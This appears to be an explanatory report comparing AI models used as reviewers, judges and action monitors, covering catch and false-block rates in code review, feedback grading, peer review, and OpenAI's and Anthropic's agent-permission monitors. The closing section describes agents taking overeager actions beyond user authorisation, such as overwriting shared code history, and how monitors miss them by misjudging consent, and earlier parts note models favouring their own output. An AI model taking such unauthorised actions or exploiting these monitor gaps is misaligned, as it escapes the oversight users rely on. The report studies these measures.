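The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and then the reason. Mahmud then reversed the order and told the models to trace the logic step by step before deciding. GPT-4.1's false block rate fell from 59% to 19%, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Similarly, GPT-4.1 mini's false block rate fell from 54% to 18% and its miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14%. Part of the effect, then, was to raise these models' threshold for blocking. But GPT-4.1's discrimination also rose, from 39 points to 72, so it became better at telling sound modules from buggy ones. Gemma 4 31B's false block rate fell from 39% to 16% while its miss rate stayed at 3.5%, and the strongest models hardly changed.

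GPT-4.1's extra misses would be worth accepting for the team in the example of reviewers A and B, which loses 20 hours to each missed defect and one hour to each false block. If the benchmark's rates held for the team's 10,000 items, the team would lose about 5,830 hours using GPT-4.1 with the verdict first and about 2,240 hours with the reasoning first. It would lose 4,000 hours by approving everything.

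Mahmud tested the two changes separately and together on three models. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding the instruction to trace the logic, with the verdict still first, lowered it by 1 point, and making both changes raised it by 13. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave one verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Gemma 4 31B, for example, approved a module and then explained that it was buggy. A gate that reads only the verdict would let that module through. With the reasoning first, the verdicts in all 15 cases were correct.

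Mahmud took the majority verdict of five runs for each of three models, and accuracy either stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five runs agreed on 93% to 94% of the items. GPT-5.4's majority was wrong on 38 items, and on 28 of those all five runs gave the same wrong verdict. Most of these errors were false blocks, though, and four misses are too few to tell how often this model's misses repeat. By contrast, Claude Haiku 5.5's majority was wrong on only nine items, and its runs disagreed on seven of them. An author who kept resubmitting one of those seven would sometimes get a different verdict. A majority of three models from different companies did no better than the best single model.

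A reviewer can block a buggy module for the wrong reason, so Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct blocks. Two models from different companies compared each explanation with the real bug, a third settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation that the models had labelled false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The strongest reviewers almost always identified the real defect when they blocked a module, but Llama 3.3 70B blocked 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both blocked a module with a faulty reset but objected to a valid construct elsewhere and never mentioned the reset, so an engineer who followed their advice would have left the bug in place.

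The models that checked the explanations needed checking themselves. Both rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 points.

### A manuscript workflow and argument graphs

Two smaller tests compared a model reviewer with exact checks, which are ordinary programs that apply a fixed rule. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) planted 27 defects, one at a time, in AI-written medical manuscripts and their supporting files. The exact checks caught all 27 and raised no false alarms on the clean versions. The researchers also asked a model to list every problem it could find, and it caught 11 of the defects.

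| Type of defect | Planted | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and totals | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions that the study design cannot support | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 5 |
| Style and analysis code | 14 | 2 |

The exact checks had an advantage because each defect was of a kind that one of them was written to detect. The model read only the manuscript's text, and several defects were in the analysis code or the reference file. Others, such as too many dashes, broke conventions that a general reviewer has no reason to enforce. Without the style and code group, the model caught 9 of 13 defects. The overall figure of 41% is imprecise, with an interval from about 22% to 61%, and Nam and colleagues made some of the defects by repeating the same change in several manuscripts. They also give no false block rate for the model, so nobody can calculate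 its discrimination. The test shows that a team may need to give a reviewer access to more files before it looks for a better model.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, used 112 short texts whose arguments people had already mapped as graphs, which link statements to the claims they support or attack. They planted 404 structural defects in the graphs, such as a missing field, a duplicate identifier or a loop in which claims support each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times and caught 93% to 100% of the defects of each type in all three runs.

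The model also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical runs on 6.2% of the correct graphs. It objected more often to graphs with exceptions, where it sometimes mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An exact check found every planted defect, never objected to a correct graph, and took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the model. A team has little reason to rely on a model for defects that a fixed rule can define.

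This test, too, depended on careful labels. The model raised 261 objections to the correct graphs, but 218 of them concerned labels that the researchers had filled in automatically, and those objections were largely justified. Bąba and Chudziak therefore counted only objections to the parts that people had annotated. Otherwise, finding real faults in the test material would have made the model look much worse than it was.

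### When defects are rare

Planted tests often contain as many defective items as sound ones, but in real work perhaps one item in fifty is defective. When defects are rarer, a smaller share of blocks is correct, even if the reviewer's two error rates stay the same. In RTLReviewBench, 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's blocks were correct. If only 2% of modules were buggy, 13% would be correct at the same error rates. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share would fall from 98% to about half. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for false citations, makes the same calculation for GPT-5.1 and finds that about 24 of every 25 flags would be false at a base rate of 2%.

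People catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 test by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which simulated baggage screening, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in an airport-scanner game. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

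If models behaved like this, a test with equal numbers of sound and defective items would greatly overstate their catch rate in real work. But some causes of the human misses may not apply to models. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to drifting attention. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that this kind of decline has no obvious counterpart in a language model that keeps no state. A reviewer that starts a new conversation for each item, with no information about earlier ones, has no way to detect whether defects are rare.

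Many systems save money by reviewing a series of items in one conversation, where earlier verdicts can affect later ones. Temkit's *AMEL* (2026) gave models the same items, some of them code to review, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model was already unsure about the item. This is the closest known counterpart to the human effect, since a reviewer of mostly sound work builds up a long run of approvals. The simplest remedy is to start a fresh conversation for each item.

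Earlier items can also have the opposite effect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) finds that the recorded outcomes of past cases and the facts of those cases shift a model's decision in opposite directions. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models pick out relevant studies from five collections, where 2.9% to 53% of the studies were relevant. Telling the models the true share of relevant studies made little difference. Judging 20 studies at once instead of one at a time changed between 6% and 27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions, depending on the collection. In the four collections where relevant studies were rare, it accepted more of them as relevant when judging 20 at once, the reverse of what the human pattern would predict.

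Hida and colleagues compared different collections, so the subject matter varied along with how rare the targets were. A team can run a cleaner test by submitting the same planted defects twice, once in a half-defective batch and once scattered among several hundred sound items. If the catch rate drops in the second run by more than chance would explain, the reviewer misses more defects when they are rare, and the lower figure is the one to use.

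Planted targets can improve people's detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues found that mixing known targets into the work and giving feedback reduced misses of rare targets, but mainly when the planted targets resembled the real ones. An earlier version, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A model that starts afresh with each item doesn't learn from planted targets, so they can only measure its performance.

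### Why a high score is weaker evidence than a low one

Planted defects tend to be easier to catch than real ones, as the artificial hardware bugs were. The code used in the tests is often easier to review as well. Mahmud's modules are at most 134 lines long and come with a complete specification, whereas a reviewer of a large project may have to work out what the code is for. Most of the defect-free modules also come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training.

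A team can plant only the types of defect it has thought of. Bąba and Chudziak had a model generate its own argument graphs, and in 24 of 112 it gave at least one argument a type that does not exist in the required scheme. The exact check could not catch this error because its rules did not list the permitted types, and the model reviewer had no criterion for it either. Near-perfect scores on the planted defects did not reveal this gap.

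If a reviewer misses most planted defects that were plainly visible to it, it will probably do no better on real ones, and the team has good reason not to rely on it. A high catch rate is evidence only that the reviewer can stop defects like those in the test, though it can also rule out the possibility that the reviewer approves everything.

Using past bug fixes can make the test more realistic. The code before a fix contains a real defect, and the code after it provides a matching version without that defect. The team should include bugs found in different ways, such as through testing, user reports and the reviewer's own blocks. Using only bugs the reviewer had already missed would make the measured catch rate too low.

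## Studies of how lenient model judges are

In the hardware tests, most models caught nearly every bug but blocked too much correct code. By contrast, when Jain and colleagues had models judge feedback on students' programs, the models accepted almost all of it, including most of the wrong feedback. Both studies included GPT-4.1, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

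The 366 faulty programs came from high-school students working on 69 Python assignments. Each of the 14 models first acted as a generator, repairing every program and writing feedback on particular lines. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14 generators. A judge received the assignment, the student's program, the generator's repaired version, the test results and the feedback. It had to analyse each piece of feedback before labelling it valid or invalid.

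Human experts labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the generators and found 453 of them invalid. Of these, 362 gave wrong advice and 91 referred to code that did not exist. The share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge exactly at those limits has a catch rate of 25%, a false block rate of 4% and a discrimination of 21 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other. Its discrimination was 37 points, well above the 21 points of a judge at the limits, although Jain and colleagues present its result as a strong model struggling as a judge.

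The newest judges in the study, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, date from the first half of 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, though researchers have tested newer judges on other kinds of work.

### The accuracy trap

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With so few invalid items, accuracy gives a misleading ranking. For 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, the rates above work out as follows:

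| | Judge at the limits | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid items blocked | 19 | 40 | 0 |
| Valid items blocked | 37 | 150 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 82% | 92.5% |
| Discrimination | 21 points | 37 points | 0 |
| Invalid share of approved items | 6.0% | 4.3% | 7.5% |

Accuracy ranks the three reviewers in the reverse order of discrimination, with the one that approves everything first. Compared with approving everything, each correct block adds one right verdict and each false block removes one, so a judge is more accurate only if more than half of its blocks are correct. When 7.5% of items are invalid, this requires a catch rate over 12 times the false block rate. A judge that wrongly blocks 4% of valid items would need to catch about half of the invalid ones.

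*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the Singapore research centre behind the study, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". That is about right for its approvals, since 6.0% of the feedback it approves is invalid, only slightly less than the 7.5% of all feedback that is. But its rare blocks are worth reading, because about a third of them are correct, which makes a blocked item more than four times as likely to be invalid as an average one.

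### Voting, vetoes and a statistical correction

A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting is the usual remedy for an unreliable judge, but it helps when each judge is right more often than not, and nearly all of these judges accepted most of the invalid feedback.

Jain and colleagues therefore had the panel reject an item if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. This veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and 4.5% of the valid feedback, a discrimination (the difference between the two rates) of 26 points. That was an improvement, but it took 14 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better alone, though with many more false blocks. The researchers also used human labels to help choose the threshold of four, so a team copying the scheme would need its own labels to set the threshold.

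A veto that let any single judge reject an item would still miss more than a quarter of the invalid items, because all 14 judges accepted them. It could also block up to about 42% of the valid items, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of them.

The study mainly aimed to estimate what share of each generator's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was too strict, estimating 75.2% for Qwen Coder Plus when the experts' figure was 92.8%, an error of 17.6 percentage points. Majority voting had a worst error of 14.8 points, largely because 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing or unusable. After the researchers repaired most of those labels, the worst error was 4.8 points for majority voting and 2.8 for the veto.

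Their last method does not combine votes at all. It models how often each judge should accept each generator's feedback:

acceptance rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*)

Here *g* is the share of the generator's feedback that is valid, *a* is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and *c* is the judge's catch rate. This is the block-rate identity rewritten for approvals. Many different solutions fit the data equally well, even though 14 generators and 14 judges give 196 observed acceptance rates and only 42 unknowns. For example, the predicted acceptance rates stay the same if all the generators are assumed to produce less invalid feedback and the judges are assumed to be correspondingly better at catching it. Without any human labels, the method's worst error was 15.8 points.

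Human labels identify the right solution. The fitting procedure penalises any solution that departs from the known quality of the labelled generators or from the judges' measured error rates, and it weights the catch rates most heavily. With one labelled generator, the method was about as good as the veto. With five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The six generators were much alike, however, so even guessing that each one matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points.

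The correction helps with comparing generators, but not with gating, because it doesn't identify which items are invalid. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's test with answers to biology questions.

### Models that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The models could not run tests. The earlier *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) showed models only correct programs, so it could not measure how often they catch buggy ones.

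One version of the prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation, and the fullest asked the model to explain any "no" and then supply a corrected program. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming tasks, the shortest and fullest prompts gave these results:

| Model | Yes or no only: catch rate / false block rate | Discrimination | With explanation and fix: catch rate / false block rate | Discrimination |
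|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% / 26% | 71 points | 99% / 36% | 63 points |
| GPT-4o | 98% / 26% | 71 points | 100% / 73% | 27 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 26% | 66 points | 95% / 34% | 60 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93% / 36% | 57 points | 95% / 49% | 46 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% / 57% | 26 points | 94% / 84% | 10 points |

All five models blocked more correct programs when the prompt asked for a fix. They also caught slightly more bugs, but most had little room to improve, so discrimination fell. This pattern occurs when a reviewer needs too little evidence to block. Small differences in the table mean little, because Jin and Chen report the fullest prompt again in another experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's false block rate is 46% instead of 36%.

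On MBPP, a larger benchmark, GPT-4o missed 19 bugs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the fullest, but its false blocks rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false blocks for each extra bug caught. The ratio would be nearly 700 to one if only one program in 50 were buggy.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false blocks. The most common, at 48%, was an alleged flaw in the program's logic, often without an example on which the program would fail. Another 14% were invented requirements, 13% were alleged mistakes at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and 12% were misreadings of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the blocks may have been fair, because a written requirement can have more than one reasonable reading and the benchmark's "correct" program follows only one.

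When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation almost always described the symptom, typically a wrong output, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o checked the explanations, so its errors affect these figures.

To reduce the false blocks, the researchers ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the block. The average false block rate on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%, and no model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any benchmark. But the method depends on good tests, and a team that has them needs a model's review less. Its more general use is to make the reviewer support each objection with a failing example, which makes the block easy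 to check.

### Why the results differ

GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. In Jain and colleagues' study, it wrongly blocked at most 16% of valid feedback, since every judge accepted at least 84%. In Jin and Chen's study, it wrongly blocked between 26% and 88% of correct programs on the two larger benchmarks. Differences in the task or prompt must account for much of the gap.

Jain and colleagues' judges wrote their analysis before the verdict and were lenient, while Jin and Chen's models gave the verdict first and were strict. Mahmud's experiment with hardware code suggests that the order partly causes this difference, because moving the reasoning ahead of the verdict made the weaker models block less. But it raised GPT-4.1's miss rate only to about 9%, well below the 75% or more typical of the feedback judges.

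The order of verdict and explanation also resolves an apparent contradiction about explanations. In Jin and Chen's prompts, the explanation came after the verdict, too late to inform it. The request for an explanation could still influence the verdict, because an instruction to explain and repair faults implies that there are some.

Two studies used prompts whose wording favoured the results they reported. Jin and Chen's fullest prompt told the model to act as a senior engineer and asked it for extra work only if it answered "no". Jain and colleagues' prompt presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's and warned that it might be invalid, but the worked example showed a judge agreeing with the assistant.

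Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how the prompt, model and reasoning effort affected grading. Ten recent models marked answers to 600 very hard exam questions, with the correct answers provided. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly varied with the prompt, but the direction of the errors did. With detailed prompts, the share of errors that were wrongly accepted answers fell by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Less reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor this share. The accuracy figure is probably too high, because for 553 of the 600 items the "true" label was the verdict reached by at least 90% of the judge set-ups, so a mistake that nearly all of them shared would have counted as correct.

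Without a reference answer, a judge that cannot solve a problem has little basis for marking other people's solutions. *No Free Labels* (2025) compares such a judge to a student who could not answer an exam question and then has to grade the exam without a key. This problem affects even the strongest models. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked calculations about a type of solar cell. With the answer key, it accepted 0.1% of wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of correct ones. Without the key, it rejected about 31% of correct ones.

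Other judges are too lenient. In experiments in three languages, models without a reference answer tended to give credit for wrong answers, and adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings. So lacking a reference makes a judge unreliable, but not predictably lenient or strict.

Giving a judge a reference answer works best when only one answer is acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well judges spot made-up answers. Their discrimination rose from about 29 points with no supporting material to 84 points with the reference answer. When many outputs would be acceptable, as with summaries, giving judges one good example did not help and may have increased false alarms. Judges can also wrongly treat the reference as the only valid answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid solutions that differed from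 the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging against references was too strict on 66 of 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete, and too lenient on only 5.

Judges also follow a reference when it is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) examines how judges assess the values that AI agents pass to software tools. When the researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, the share of correct values that judges accepted fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks, and the share of wrong values they accepted rose by 20 to 58 points. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an incorrect reference solution led judges to give some correct student answers almost no marks.

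The judges in the study by Jain and colleagues compared each piece of feedback with a repaired program written by the same generator, which may explain some of their leniency. If the generator misunderstood the bug, its repair and its feedback would tend to agree, and the judge would receive a wrong claim with matching evidence. Judging the same feedback again without the repaired program would test this explanation with little extra work.

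**Kind of error.** A program is wrong if it fails on a single input, but advice can identify the mistake correctly and still propose a bad remedy. Jin and Chen's buggy programs also came largely from benchmarks with injected faults, which tend to be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. That cannot be the main reason for the difference, because most of Mahmud's hardware bugs were a model's own mistakes and the reviewers still caught nearly all of them. Those reviewers could compare the code with a complete specification, whereas a judge of advice has to work out what the student was trying to do.

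None of these factors explains the gap alone, and nobody has run both tasks with both prompts. Recent comparisons with human experts also suggest that a judge's strictness depends on the task. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the Claude and Gemini judges were stricter than lawyers, with more than three wrongful rejections for each wrongful acceptance. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges, including Gemini, were more lenient than the experts. GPT-5.4 came closest to the experts' strictness on the legal questions and was the most reliable judge on the Arabic ones. A claim that "model judges are lenient" or "model reviewers are too strict" describes the task that was tested, so a team should measure both error rates on its own task.

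### Judges of scientific papers

Peer review is a harder case because a paper has no answer key and experts often disagree about it. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews with those of five automated systems on 600 papers submitted to three leading machine-learning conferences. A model scored each review on criteria such as depth, the share of known flaws it found, and whether it put serious flaws first.

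One of the systems, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws on a pooled list, while human reviews found 31%. The researchers also checked whether reviews differed between the 404 accepted and 196 rejected papers. Human reviews scored about five points higher on critical flaws for rejected papers, and their scores on novelty and minor flaws also differed. Across the five systems, only one measure for one system differed by more than chance would explain, so their reviews would give an editor little help in choosing between papers.

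However, the comparison favours the humans. The conferences based their decisions on the human reviews, so those reviews were bound to be related to the outcome, whereas the automated reviews had no influence on it. The automated scores for critical flaws also varied about twice as much from paper to paper, so a five-point gap like the human one could easily have gone undetected. The automated systems are also specialised and built on older models, so the result may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

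Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, did find that their reviewing agent could partly tell accepted papers from rejected ones. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-R1, predicted the outcomes of 100 conference submissions, half of them accepted, with 73.7% accuracy. On an evenly split sample, that is a discrimination of about 47 points. The task was easier than PRISM's because every rejected paper had a human score of 4 or less and every accepted paper had 6 or more, which excluded the borderline papers on which human reviewers disagree most. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment at one conference suggesting that as many as 23% of acceptance decisions may depend on which reviewers a paper happens to get.

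The main experiment in *LLM-REVal* used the same reviewing agent to compare 100 human papers with papers that DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. The model-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairings and the human one in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. To save time and cost, the writing agent had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The reviewing agent had no means of checking this, so a high score from a text-only reviewer is weak evidence that the reported work took place.

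Li and colleagues attribute the preference for model-written papers to style, since these papers are more concise and use a more varied vocabulary. They also found that the agent kept marking down some human papers that discussed risks or fairness, even after several revisions. Moving the threshold would not remove these errors, because they depend on something other than quality. A lower threshold would admit more good human papers, but also more papers in the favoured style. The agent's comments were still useful, because human judges also rated papers higher after revisions based on them.

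### When judges make the same mistakes

A DeepSeek model's preference for DeepSeek's papers might be self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Self-preference matters wherever the same model writes and reviews, as in many coding tools. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the hardware study, both models that checked explanations also favoured those from their own company.

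Not every study finds that judges are lenient toward models from their own company. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) counted how often each of three judges accepted an answer that the other two rejected, and found no meaningful difference between answers from the judge's own company and answers from others. *Legal Research Bench* also reports no such leniency, because each judge agreed least with the experts about its own company's models. That evidence is weaker, since a judge that was too lenient toward those models would also disagree with the experts.

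Using a judge from another company removes self-preference but not the mistakes that models share. If Jain and colleagues' 14 judges had each missed 75% of invalid items independently, all 14 would have missed the same item about 2% of the time, but they did so more than a quarter of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when models marked answers to medical questions. When one judge made an error, three others repeated it in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. The three judges' middle verdict never beat the best single judge, though the researchers picked that judge with hindsight.

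Giving model judges outside evidence makes them less likely to all accept the same false claim. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims without reference texts, and none when it had trusted ones. The judges' errors still overlapped somewhat even with the texts.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used teams of AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software. In one campaign, more than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, an encryption library. They reported that an attacker could send altered messages and learn secrets from differences in how the software rejected them. Some passages of the paper describe all 80 agents as endorsing this finding, but in the detailed account, ten agents examined and unanimously confirmed it, including a more capable model acting as arbiter.

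The flaw did not exist. An altered message that passes the first check yields a wrong decryption key, not the real one as the agents had assumed. The wrong key fails a later check, so an attacker sees the same response either way. Another agent, starting afresh, compiled the software, ran three test cases and found that the relevant responses were identical.

The agents were reviewing a claim that sound code was flawed, so confirming it was too lenient, even though blaming sound code can look like over-strictness. They would also have confirmed the claim if it had been true, so their verdict on this item carried no information. This was a failure of discrimination, and a different threshold would not have helped because all ten agents were convinced. One case cannot give a rate, and Agarwal's agents rejected about 79% of some 171 candidate flaws across all the campaigns. But the case does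 show how misleading a count of votes can be. If each agent had a one-in-five chance of confirming a false claim, and the agents erred independently, all ten would confirm only about one false claim in ten million.

Unanimous rejections can also be wrong. In another campaign, the agents all dismissed a flaw in an image-colour library because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent with different instructions then found a way to trigger it with a 4.8-kilobyte file, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time, and that the errors of more capable models overlap more. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch each other's.

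The value of adding a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches and how many false blocks it adds, not on its overall catch rate. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, a model from one company found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that another company's models had approved.

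## Monitors that approve or deny an agent's actions

A coding agent's settings usually let it read and edit the files in one project and run ordinary commands there. For anything else, such as contacting a website or changing files elsewhere, it has to ask permission. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a monitor that answers these requests in place of the user. The action runs as soon as the monitor approves it, so a wrong approval can do immediate damage.

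Both companies have published how often their monitor approves ordinary requests and how often it stops actions known to be dangerous, so readers can compare the two rates.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

According to OpenAI, Auto-review reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the relevant commands with their output, and the proposed action before it approves or denies a request to leave Codex's sandbox. If it denies the action, it gives a reason, and Codex receives an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can deny it again.

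*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

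Trębacz and colleagues calculated the headline approval rate of 99.1% from a sample of OpenAI's own Codex sessions in March 2026. It is the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review also approved. Because it excludes requests that users refused, it mainly measures false blocks. If the users were always right, Auto-review's false block rate was 0.9%. If some users approved requests without reading them, a few of the denials may have been correct, which would make the false block rate lower.

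In another test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user authorised, for example by weakening a security setting or making an irreversible change. If it catches real dangerous actions at the same rate, the share of real requests that were dangerous cannot exceed the block rate divided by 0.903. Auto-review denied seven of 720 real requests, or 0.97%, so at most about 1.1% were dangerous, and it let through at most about one dangerous request.

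Little supports that assumption. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions, so the catch rate on real ones is unknown. Synthetic cases may also be easier to catch, as the artificial bugs were in Mahmud's hardware tests. If Auto-review caught only 30% of real dangerous actions, the same seven denials could mean that agents requested as many as 23 and Auto-review approved 16 of them, and the approval rate would still be 99%.

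The synthetic actions don't have harmless counterparts either. Subtracting 0.9% from 90.3% gives an apparent discrimination of 89 percentage points, but some of that gap may come from differences between synthetic and real sessions.

None of these figures covers the 93% of actions that took place inside the sandbox. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors but left out Auto-review because most of the harm in its tests happens inside the project, and Codex would never have asked for a review of it.

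### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode is the equivalent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), it lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can inspect and reverse the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier model that allows or blocks each one.

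The classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would block, it considers the action again and reasons before deciding. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision.

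| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage mostly changes the threshold. On the real actions, discrimination is 85 points after the first stage and 83 after both. But users would have far fewer harmless actions blocked. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 10,000 actions the first stage alone would block about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 850 harmless ones, while both stages together would block about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones.

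The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The cases are actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the set lacks any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, and scores are usually better on cases used for tuning than on new ones. The synthetic set is larger and gives a lower miss rate, but it tests only data leaks, so it cannot replace the 52 real cases.

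In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Rewording works better for rules about types of action than for rules about consent. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models on 2,643 synthetic actions and added examples and counterexamples to each written rule. All 23 models compared then caught more violations, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. One model went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while the share of 252 harmless actions that it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Changing the threshold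 alone could not have improved both rates. Beno works for a company called Agent Approve, so outside replication would help. Consent is harder to define in advance than a forbidden type of action because it depends on what the user said in that session.

Customers' records are harder to interpret because a denial may be a false block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial and presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one. A Gusto engineer's remark that the denials he saw made sense is more informative because it concerns whether the blocks were correct. Gusto could estimate the share of correct denials by reading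 a random sample of them.

Someone may also try to deceive an agent or its monitor deliberately, and neither company presents its monitor as a guarantee against that.

### Are people better approvers?

A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still be better than the person it replaces. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

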